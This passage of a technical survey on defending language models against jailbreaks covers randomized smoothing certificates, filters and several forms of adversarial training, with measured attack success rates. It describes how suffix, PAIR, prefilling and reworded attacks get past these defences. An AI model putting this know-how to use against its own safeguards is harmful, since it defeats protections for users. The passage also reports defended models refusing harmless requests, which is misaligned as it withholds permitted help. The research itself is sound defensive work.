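With *q* at 10% and random replacements, two copies reduced the success rate of suffixes from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

The certificate for SmoothLLM rests on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let the prompt have *m* characters, *s* of them in the suffix, and let the defence replace *M*. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then

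α = Σ C(*s*, *i*) · C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*), summed over *i* ≥ *k*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. (This leaves out the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.) The vote succeeds with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) · α*ᵗ* · (1 − α)*ᴺ*⁻*ᵗ*, summed over *t* ≥ *N*/2.

Suppose a prompt has ten characters, five of them in the adversarial suffix. The defence replaces two characters at random, and changing any character in the suffix breaks the attack. Both changes miss the suffix with probability 5/10 · 4/9, or 22%, so α, the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack, is 78%. The defence succeeds with probability 78% for one copy, 95% for two, 87% for three and 99% for ten. Two copies do better than three because a tie counts as a success, so one safe answer out of two is enough.

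The attacker chooses the suffix, so the defender can't ensure that the assumption holds. Erase-and-check depends on how well the defender's own filter works, which is much easier to test.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and concluded that it rarely holds in practice. As they changed more characters, the success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. For random replacements on Llama 2, it followed the curve

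success rate ≈ 0.292 · *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

On this curve, the success rate never falls below 1.3%, however many characters are changed. Some of the remaining successes may be measurement errors, because Robey and colleagues found that models replied to heavily altered prompts by saying the input was meaningless, and that common judging methods counted these replies as successful attacks.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow the attack a small probability, at most ε, of still working once at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed. This multiplies the formula for α by 1 − ε. In their worked case, the developer accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve gives *k* = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 replaced characters, one copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least 93%. They recommend ten copies for an overall guarantee of 95%, but by their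 formula two copies give 99.5%.

The new certificate fits the data better but has a narrow scope. The developer has to estimate ε from known attacks on a particular model, and the proof assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. A suffix optimised to survive random changes could have a much higher ε. The measurements cover only two models with seven billion parameters.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a simpler condition for any defence that votes over independent copies. The vote succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

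α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2*N*)).

Here ε is the failure rate of the whole vote. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 89%. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but by the exact formula, about 70% is enough. For two copies, α would have to exceed 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee. The main difficulty also remains, because α still depends on the attack.

### What voting costs, and how the defences compare

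SmoothLLM runs the protected model *N* times for each prompt, typically up to 20 times. Robey and colleagues consider this a small amount of computation next to the roughly 256,000 model calls needed to find one suffix. But the attacker may be able to reuse that suffix many times, while the defender has to make the extra calls for every prompt, including harmless ones.

Altering characters also makes harmless prompts harder to answer. Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters altered. This loss was one reason Ji and colleagues voted over paraphrases instead. Lin and colleagues combine the two methods. They alter each copy at random, repair it by rewording or spelling correction, and take the vote. If the vote favours answering, the user gets a reply to the original prompt.

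They compared this combination with the older defences, using attacks prepared against unprotected models. The last column for each model shows accuracy on InstructionFollow, the set of harmless instructions with checkable requirements:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B: suffix | PAIR | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: suffix | PAIR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 32% | 61.6% |
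| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 37.7% | 0% | 32% | 61.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 6% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 24% | 31.3% |
| Alter, repair and vote | 0% | 20% | 36.7% | 1.0% | 10% | 58.0% |

The perplexity filter stopped every suffix with almost no loss of performance, but barely helped against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent. Erase-and-check stopped most PAIR attacks, which its guarantee doesn't cover, but accuracy on harmless instructions fell by almost half. That is far worse than the 2 to 3% of harmless prompts that Kumar and colleagues' filters rejected, and suggests that providing the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy on realistic requests.

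The combined method kept nearly all of the accuracy, probably in large part because it answers the original prompt, while SmoothLLM returns an answer to an altered copy. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the repair step contributes. Ten copies took 7.7 seconds, and one took 0.7 seconds. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and, on Llama 2, still kept the success rate of suffixes at or below 1%.

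When PAIR could test its prompts on the protected Vicuna, its success rate rose to 60% against SmoothLLM, 22% against the combined method and 12% against erase-and-check. Lin and colleagues did not adapt the suffix search this way, because it needs gradients and can't calculate them through random edits and rewording. Robey and colleagues avoided this problem for SmoothLLM by attacking a substitute that blurs the tokens smoothly. The resulting suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones, either because SmoothLLM is hard to attack or because the substitute was a poor match for it.

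## Adversarial training on attack strings

Filters, paraphrasers and voting do not change the model they protect, so its refusals remain fragile against any attack that gets past them. Adversarial training is meant to make the refusals themselves more robust.

### The objective

The standard formula comes from image recognition. For adversarial suffixes, it is

min over θ of E[ max over *s* in *S* of ℓ(θ; *x* + *s*, *y*) ].

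Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a harmful request and *y* for the refusal that the developer wants. The attacker can append any suffix *s* from a set *S*, such as all strings of 20 tokens. The loss ℓ is −log p(*y* | *x* + *s*), which is large when the model is unlikely to refuse, and E is the average over the harmful requests in the training data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the suffix that makes a refusal least likely, and the developer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even with that suffix.

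Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, because *S* is too large to search exhaustively. Developers instead train on the most effective suffixes that a limited search finds, so a model that resists those suffixes may still fail against one from a better search.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, add the suffix to the weighted sum used in ordinary refusal training:

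min over θ of { α · E[−log p(refusal | *x* + *s*\*)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(answer | *u*)] }.

The search found the suffix *s*\* for request *x*, *u* is a harmless request, and α again sets the balance. The search is for a suffix that makes a compliant opening likely, which is not quite the same as making a refusal unlikely. In practice the difference is small, because the two openings share a total probability of at most 1. If a suffix gives the compliant opening 90%, a refusal can have at most 10%, and the loss on the refusal is at least 2.3.

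One training step goes like this:

1. Take a few harmful requests and search for a suffix for each one, using the model in its current state.
2. Calculate the loss on a refusal for each request with its suffix.
3. Take a few ordinary instructions with good answers and calculate the loss on those answers.
4. Add the two losses, weighted by α and 1 − α, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the sum.

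The search then starts again, because the parameters have changed and the old suffixes may no longer work.

### Why the model also needs ordinary data

If the developer trained only on harmful prompts, a model that gave a refusal a probability of 99% after any input would have a loss of only 0.01, so further training would do little to teach it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the training data also included ordinary instructions, the same model would give their correct answers a probability of at most 1%, for a loss of at least 4.6 on each. Jain and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone quickly produced a model that refused everything.

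In refusal training, every attacked example has the same correct answer, so a model can fit them all by always refusing. Image classifiers don't have this problem. An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the developer can attack every picture in the training data and keep its label. Because the labels vary, no single answer is right for all the pictures.

Ordinary data closes only part of this gap. In the objective above, suffixes follow harmful requests but never harmless ones, so a model could learn to refuse anything that ends in gibberish. Models trained to refuse requests with altered characters developed a similar tendency. Few people end a harmless request with gibberish, but pasted code or a garbled table might also trigger a refusal, and general tests of usefulness would hardly reveal the problem.

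### Training on attacks that people wrote

Finding an adversarial suffix takes thousands of model evaluations, compared with a few gradient steps for an attack on an image. Jain and colleagues wrote that a single strong attack string can take up to several hours to find, even on multiple GPUs, and considered it infeasible to repeat the search throughout training. They instead tried training on a large collection of prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies, which Ganguli and colleagues had published in 2022. These prompts don't change as the model does, so this version of the training has no inner maximum.

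Jain et al. (2023) fine-tuned the raw LLaMA-7B model on the instructions used to create Alpaca, and drew 20% of the training examples from harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. They also trained the finished Alpaca model for 500 more steps on the same mixture.

| Training | AlpacaEval score | Success of plain requests | Success with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ordinary instructions only | 48.51 | 95% | 96% |
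| LLaMA, 20% harmful prompts | 44.97 | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca, 500 more steps, 20% harmful prompts | 47.39 | 89% | 95% |

The training made almost no difference to suffix attacks, and it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7% when it started from LLaMA. Jain and colleagues were not surprised that it helped so little against suffixes, since the model trained on human-written prompts in ordinary language and never saw an optimised suffix, most of which are not ordinary language. The run that started from Alpaca fits this explanation, because the model refused a few more harmful requests without a suffix, but adding one undid nearly all of the gain.

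The LLaMA run is weaker evidence about carry-over. The model still complied with 94% of plain requests, so it had hardly learned to refuse, and we can't tell from it whether refusal survives a suffix. The high compliance is odd, because other researchers found that refusals in 5% of the training data were enough to stop most toxic prompts. Perhaps the written prompts were too unlike AdvBench's terse instructions.

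A stricter variant, which lowered the probability of the harmful reply in the data as well as raising the probability of a refusal, failed. When 20% of the prompts were harmful, the model responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With 10% or 5%, it repeated a single token.

### A pool of suffixes that grows with the model

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found a cheaper way to train on optimised suffixes. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), doesn't start each search from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them bit by bit as the model changes:

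1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Improve each with five steps of greedy coordinate gradient on the current model, and put it back.
3. Update the model on these eight prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

After 500 updates, the model has trained on 4,000 attacked examples. Generating a suffix from scratch takes about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so generating 4,000 would take over 1,300 processor-hours. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours, including the training. However, even a suffix that survives every reset gets only about 110 search steps on average, compared with 500 in the attack that Jain and colleagues used.

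R2D2 also pushes the model both towards refusal and away from compliance, as in the variant that collapsed, but with a different formula. If *p* is the probability of the compliant opening, the push away from it is

−log(1 − *p*).

This loss is 0.105 when *p* is 10%, 0.01 when it is 1%, and 0.001 when it is 0.1%, so training has little left to gain once compliance is unlikely. Reversing the training on a harmful reply instead minimises log *p*, which has no lower limit. Going from 1% to 0.1% reduces log *p* as much as going from 10% to 1%, so training can keep lowering it until the model is damaged. This difference probably explains why R2D2 remained usable, although neither group tested the two formulas side by side.

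Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base Mistral-7B model and compared the result with Zephyr-7B, which was built from the same model with similar training but was not taught to avoid harmful replies. The table also includes Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers had used several rounds of human-written attacks. All figures are attack success rates on 400 harmful requests.

| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
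|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search on the model itself | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Suffixes prepared on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Persuasive rewording | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 was the best defence against suffixes in the HarmBench comparison. Suffixes prepared on other models also failed, which suggests that the training did more than make it harder to search for a working suffix. R2D2 gave little protection against PAIR and TAP. Llama 2 resisted those two attacks far better, although it was much weaker against suffixes.

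Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to how different these attacks are from the one used in training, and recommend training on several kinds. Part of the difference may be whether the attack changes the request. A suffix leaves the request intact, as does a written jailbreak, which is a fixed text with the request inserted. In PAIR, TAP and persuasive rewording, a language model rewrites the request itself. R2D2 may have taught the model to recognise a plainly worded harmful request whatever surrounds it, which wouldn't help when the request is reworded. This doesn't explain why the success rate of prompts that a language model wrote in a single attempt, without feedback from the target, fell from 60% to 7.2%, so feedback seems to matter as well.

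The R2D2 model was also vulnerable to requests that came with a longer piece of text. Without any attack, it complied with 48% of these requests, compared with 1% of short, self-contained ones. With attack suffixes, the rates were 21% and 0%. The drop from 48% to 21% suggests that a suffix can even make such a model more likely to refuse, as one would expect if gibberish has become a cue for refusal.

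It is hard to judge how much usefulness the R2D2 model lost. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the method preserves general performance. But Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained differently. They call Zephyr the natural comparison and compare R2D2 with it on robustness, but not on MT-Bench. MT-Bench also doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

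### Short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes give an attacker more tokens to work with, but training on them takes more memory and time. Fu and colleagues argue that training on short suffixes is enough, because protection against suffixes of length *M* requires training suffixes whose length grows only with √*M*.

They prove it for a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems. The prompt contains *N* worked examples, each with *d* input numbers and a result, followed by a new set of inputs whose result the model has to predict. The attacker appends *M* more examples and can shift the inputs of each by a limited distance. If the model trains against *M*₁ such examples and later faces *M*₂, its average squared error is at most of the order

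*d* + *d*²/*N* + *N*² · *M*₂² / *M*₁⁴.

Only the last term depends on the lengths. It stays the same when *M*₁ grows in proportion to the square root of *M*₂, so an attack four times as long requires training suffixes twice as long. The formula does not give a safe starting length, so it doesn't follow, for instance, that training on ten-token suffixes is enough against 100-token attacks.

The proof assumes that the added examples don't greatly outnumber the original ones, that the permitted shift grows with √*d*, and that training starts from particular values and runs indefinitely. It also replaces the true training loss with an upper limit that is easier to analyse. The attacker in the proof only wants a wrong prediction, whereas a jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer. The error bound is loose because, when *M*₁ = √*M*₂, its last term is of order *N*², which for a long prompt can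 exceed the order-*d* error of a model that always predicts zero.

Fu and colleagues trained five open models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. To save time, they searched for each training suffix in 150 steps of 64 candidates. The total of 9,600 candidates is under 4% of what a full-strength attack tries. Training on 20-token suffixes still cut the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

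When training and testing used the same search, attack success rates rose with √*M*₂ / *M*₁ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish the square root. Longer attacks succeed more often and longer training suffixes protect better, so *M*₂ / *M*₁ might fit about as well. Long suffixes are also harder to optimise because extra tokens enlarge the search space, as Jain and colleagues point out, so a longer suffix is not always a stronger attack on a fixed budget.

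Two other kinds of suffix attack almost never succeeded after training, so there was nothing to correlate. For another two, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation appeared only on some models. On Llama 3, it was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ.

The results for attacks without suffixes are similar to those for R2D2. DeepInception, which they tested alongside PAIR, places the request inside a fixed role play:

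| Suffix length in training | Training time, Vicuna-7B | DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | PAIR, Vicuna-7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 76% | 84% | 71% |
| 5 tokens | 10.2 hours | 39% | 53% | 20% |
| 10 tokens | 11.3 hours | 15% | 48% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 13.8 hours | 0% | 42% | 25% |
| 50 tokens | 20.4 hours | 0% | 55% | 26% |

Training with suffixes of 20 or more tokens gave complete protection against the role play. Against PAIR, even five-token suffixes helped considerably, more than R2D2 had, but longer ones brought no steady improvement. The gain at five tokens may come mostly from the extra training in refusing rather than from the suffixes. Training a model on the same requests without suffixes would have shown how much of the gain came from the refusal training alone.

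Choosing 20 tokens instead of 50 saves about a third of the training time, and attacking embeddings saves far more. On AlpacaEval, the trained models won close to half or more of their comparisons with text-davinci-003, but all of them had lost some quality, and text-davinci-003 was a low standard by 2025.

### Traps for the search

TrapSuffix, the defence that Du and colleagues propose, needs no search during training. The developer chooses 100 rare strings as traps, generates random suffixes, and makes a second version of each in which traps replace some of the tokens. Fine-tuning then has four aims besides keeping the model useful:

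- A suffix with a trap should look better to the attacker than one without, because it gives the compliant opening a lower loss.
- That loss should still be high enough that the model doesn't comply.
- The gradient should point to a trap as the most promising token to swap in.
- After a trap, the model should give a harmless reply that isn't worded as a refusal.

An attacker who follows the gradient should then get stuck among suffixes that look promising but don't work, or find a working one that contains a trap. The harmless reply is meant to fool attackers who check only for refusal phrases and so stop too early, but it wouldn't fool an attacker with a better test of success. All of AutoDAN's supposed successes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were harmless replies of this kind.

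The developer can recognise a trapped prompt by looking for the 100 strings, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as stopped if its prompt contains one. On that count, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently because 0.01 in the results table became a percentage.) Counting every harmful reply gives a less flattering picture. Each attack had 300 attempts, spread over Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B:

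| Attack | Successes, no defence | Successes, TrapSuffix | Of these, with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 106 | 9 | 4 |
| Probe, a faster variant | 91 | 5 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 3 |
| JSAA, a random search | 256 | 15 | 10 |
| Transfer, a search for reusable suffixes | 208 | 91 | 91 |

In total, 124 of 1,500 attempts, or 8%, produced a harmful reply. The developer can still block the 109 that contain a trap, but only by checking prompts before answering them, which makes TrapSuffix partly a filter. False alarms could then be a problem, because a single trap sets off the alarm and the rule for setting that threshold requires only that about 80% of ordinary prompts stay below it.

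The training and test requests both come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 requests, so the model was apparently tested on requests it had been trained on. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 points for Llama 3, 1.5 for Qwen and 4.2 for Vicuna.

### Robustness, or an obstacle to the optimiser?

Some defences for image classifiers only disrupt the gradient that attackers use to find harmful inputs. Those inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them with a search that needs no gradient or by preparing the attack on an undefended copy of the model. TrapSuffix is designed to mislead the attacker's search, so it may have the same weakness.

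Both attacks mostly failed against the defended models. JSAA, which doesn't use gradients, fell from 256 successes to 15. Suffixes that Du and colleagues optimised on the undefended models never worked on the defended versions. The second result is weaker evidence for the traps, because suffixes are fragile and almost any fine-tuning might break them. Fine-tuning the same models on ordinary data alone would show whether the traps matter.

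Some of the protection is probably real but has little to do with traps. Until a trap looks attractive enough, the first two aims together only raise the loss of the compliant opening after random suffixes. Once it does, training instead raises that loss after trapped suffixes. Both make the model less likely to comply, much as ordinary refusal training does. When Du and colleagues removed any one or two of the four aims, greedy coordinate gradient still failed on all 25 requests they tried. But it had succeeded on only four of them without any defence, so this test could not have revealed much.

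The same weakness affects Du and colleagues' tests with an informed attacker. They let greedy coordinate gradient avoid every trap on Qwen and raised its budget to as many as 4,000 steps, but it never succeeded. With no successes in 25 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%, and this attack had succeeded only 28% of the time on the undefended Qwen. The Transfer attack would have been a harder test. It found 91 working suffixes on the defended models, so such suffixes still exist, but Du and colleagues did not try it with the traps forbidden.

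## Adversarial training on embeddings and inner activations

Training on adversarial suffixes is slow because the developer has to search for tokens that work. The developer can skip this search by making small changes to the tokens' embeddings, or to the activations in later layers, and training the model to refuse anyway. No user can type such an input, so it isn't obvious why this training should also stop attacks made of real tokens.

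### Why vectors are cheap to attack

The gradient is a poor guide to swapping whole tokens, but an attacker who can change the numbers in an embedding directly only has to follow it in small steps. For a harmful request *x* and a harmful reply *ŷ*, each step is

δ ← δ + η · sign(∇ log p(*ŷ* | *x* + δ)),

where δ stands for the amounts added to the embeddings so far and η for the step size. Suppose three numbers in an embedding are 0.31, −0.12 and 0.05, the gradient is positive for the first two and negative for the third, and η is 0.001. The step changes them to 0.311, −0.119 and 0.049. It adjusts every number in every token of the request at the same time.

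*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps per attack. Each step takes one forward pass through the model to calculate the probability and one backward pass to calculate the gradient, so an attack takes 20 passes. R2D2, which trains on a pool of suffixes, takes 2,570 passes for its five steps of suffix search, because each step also tests 512 candidates.

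### CAT and its two losses

In continuous adversarial training (CAT), as Xhonneux and colleagues call their method, the attack may shift the embedding of every token in the request, but only by a limited distance:

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token *i*.

They set ε as a share of the average length of the model's embeddings: 5% for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 7.5% for Zephyr-7B. If δ\* is the attack found within this limit, CAT adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

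E[ −log p(*y* | *x* + δ\*) + log p(*ŷ* | *x* + δ\*) ] + E[ −log p(answer | *u*) ].

The first average is the loss on harmful requests. It falls when the attacked model becomes more likely to give the refusal *y*, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and less likely to give the harmful reply. The second average is the loss on ordinary conversations *u*, which is included to keep the model useful. CAT trains on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

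The term log p(*ŷ*) has no lower limit, and a similar penalty ruined the models that Jain and colleagues trained in 2023. CAT avoids this with cut-offs, beyond which further progress on harmful requests barely lowers the loss. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's penalty, −log(1 − *p*), which levels off without a cut-off. They found no setting that made the model robust and kept it useful, so that penalty alone probably doesn't explain why R2D2 remained usable.

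### CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations

Their other method, CAPO, learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are p₀:

*h* = log [ p(*y* | *x* + δ\*) / p₀(*y* | *x*) ] − log [ p(*ŷ* | *x* + δ\*) / p₀(*ŷ* | *x*) ].

The value *h* measures how much more strongly the trained model prefers the refusal under attack than the original model did without an attack. CAPO minimises (*h* − 1/(2β))². With β at 0.25, the target for *h* is 2, so the preference should grow by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. If the original model gave the refusal 20 times the probability of the harmful reply, the trained model should give it about 148 times the probability under attack.

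A stronger preference than that raises the loss again, so training does not push the model further from the original. CAPO therefore does not need a separate set of ordinary conversations. However, the loss includes no harmless requests, so it preserves the model's answers to them only indirectly, by keeping the changes to the model small.

### What the tests of 2024 found

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small open models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column shows how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

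| Model | Suffix success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100% |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100% |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100% |
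| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% |

(The paper's table labels the Zephyr version CAPO, but its text treats the same results as CAT's. The text also gives 40% instead of 60% for PAIR against R2D2.)

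Training on shifted embeddings sharply reduced the success of suffixes on all five models, although the training included no suffixes. Protection against PAIR was less consistent. CAT made no difference on Phi-3 and little on Mistral, but it cut the success rate on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10%. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3. With 40 requests, zero successes are still compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. Another attack, which fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance, succeeded against the CAPO-trained Phi-3 17.5% of the time.

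Xhonneux and colleagues also trained models with CAPO's loss but no attack, to see how much the attack contributed. The success rate of suffix attacks fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3, so the attack was essential. But it didn't need many steps. A version of CAPO with one large step instead of ten reduced the success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the full version, though it also reduced accuracy on exam questions slightly more.

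A full training run took 234,000 passes with CAT and 552,960 with CAPO, compared with about 166 million for R2D2. The paper's reduction of "299 times" is for CAPO, and CAT's would be about 708 times. Both figures assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, but the HarmBench paper describes 500 updates with eight attacks each. Processor time gives a fairer comparison. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT's 780 updates take about 42 minutes on one A100 processor, while R2D2 took 128 processor-hours.

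### Refusing the grammar of a request

R2D2 scored higher on MMLU than the undefended Zephyr but answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests. This is possible because testers usually give a model MMLU questions without the markers that separate the user's turn from the reply, and a model that often refuses in conversation may not refuse at all in this format. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the markers, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr with CAT refused 217, although it had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests. The other trained models refused at most 20.

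The harmful requests used in training are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the models partly learned to refuse the imperative form itself. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. The CAT-trained Mistral complied with 15% of politely worded harmful requests, and the CAT-trained Phi-3 with 10%. These rates may be too low because the automatic judge missed some harmful answers.

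### Attacking the inner layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the model. In 2024, Casper and colleagues had used an untargeted version, in which the attack only makes the desired reply less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a target. If *f*(*x*) stands for the activations at some layer, the attack looks for the δ that minimises

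−log p(*ŷ* | *f*(*x*) + δ),

where *ŷ* is again a harmful reply. The model then learns to refuse despite δ. The untargeted version worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

On Llama 2, which has 32 layers, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the shift in each. They changed only the activations for the prompt, not the reply. CAT shifts only the embeddings, and the disturbance passes through the later layers from there. Latent training also disturbs the activations directly in later layers, where they represent more abstract features. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that this would reach the parts of the model that produce harmful replies, which ordinary fine-tuning may only suppress. They took their harmful replies from Zephyr and their refusals from Llama 2, so the refusals varied, whereas CAT used a single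 sentence.

The version they tested attacks the embeddings as well as the four inner layers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where prefilling means that the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply:

| Training | Suffix success | PAIR success | Prefilling success | MMLU | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8 | 100% |
| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 63.9 | 100% |
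| Refusal training with attacks on embeddings and inner layers | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3 | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the reduction in suffix attack success here, unlike in the comparison by Xhonneux's group. Including attacks in training made more difference against PAIR. The true success rates may be lower throughout, since the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the attacks judged successful had failed.

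The researchers did not train Llama 3 on embedding attacks alone, so these figures don't show what the inner layers contribute. On Llama 2, the combined training gave the best average robustness. The resulting model also answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 94.4% for the model trained on embedding attacks alone. The standard errors are 1.6 and 2.8 points, so that difference could easily be chance.

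The combined training took nine times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore took more than 700 times as many passes as the combined method, but only about 36 times as many processor-hours. Many of R2D2's passes can run in parallel, so counting passes exaggerates how much computation the combined method saves.

### Why shifted vectors should protect against real tokens

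Swapping a token shifts its embedding, so a model that withstood every shift would withstand every swap. CAT allows only small shifts, however, so the simplest explanation, that embedding attacks include token attacks, does not hold. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, while the limit for Mistral is 0.05 times that length. A suffix also adds tokens to the prompt, which shifting existing embeddings cannot do.

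A small shift in an embedding may do as much damage as a new token if it points in the right direction. Mistral's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so a random shift has only about 1/64 of its length along the gradient, which is the most damaging direction. A random token swap that moves an embedding by 1.4 times its length would therefore move it only about 0.02 lengths along the gradient, while a small shift that follows the gradient exactly can move it up to 0.05. This estimate is rough, because a suffix search picks the best of many swaps and the gradient is unreliable over distances as large as a swap.

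The two kinds of attack may also have the same effect inside the model. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes work mainly by pushing the activations away from refusal. An embedding attack aimed at a harmful reply probably causes a similar push, and a model that learns to refuse despite the push should do so whatever caused it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. They subtract the refusal direction from the activations, using only its most stable dimensions, and train the model to refuse anyway. This method doesn't require searching for an attack.

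There is some evidence that robustness to embedding attacks is linked to robustness to suffix attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under the two attacks across Gemma models with different training settings, though the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models. When they removed the limit on the embedding attack, it broke every model they had trained, so the training offers little protection against someone who runs an open model and can change its embeddings at will.

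### The theory of April 2026

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a proof for the same kind of simplified system as in the earlier theory of suffix length, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems from *N* worked examples. Here, a matrix first converts each input into an embedding. In training, the attack may shift the embedding of each example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead shifts the original inputs of the last *M* examples by up to ρ. The average squared error is then at most of the order

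(1 + *M*ρ²/*N*²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ*ₙ*⁴) / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and *n* is the number of dimensions of an embedding. Since ε appears only in the denominator, training with larger shifts lowers the bound on the error. The matrix connects the two attacks because it turns every shift of an input into a shift of an embedding, which is the kind of shift the model was trained on.

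The proof also shares other simplifications with the earlier one: it uses particular starting values, an upper limit on the training loss instead of the loss itself, and an attacker who wants any wrong prediction. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, and an embedding has no more dimensions than the input.

The proof's setup differs from a language model mainly because its inputs, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. The proof therefore doesn't cover the jump from one token to another, which makes the protection surprising.

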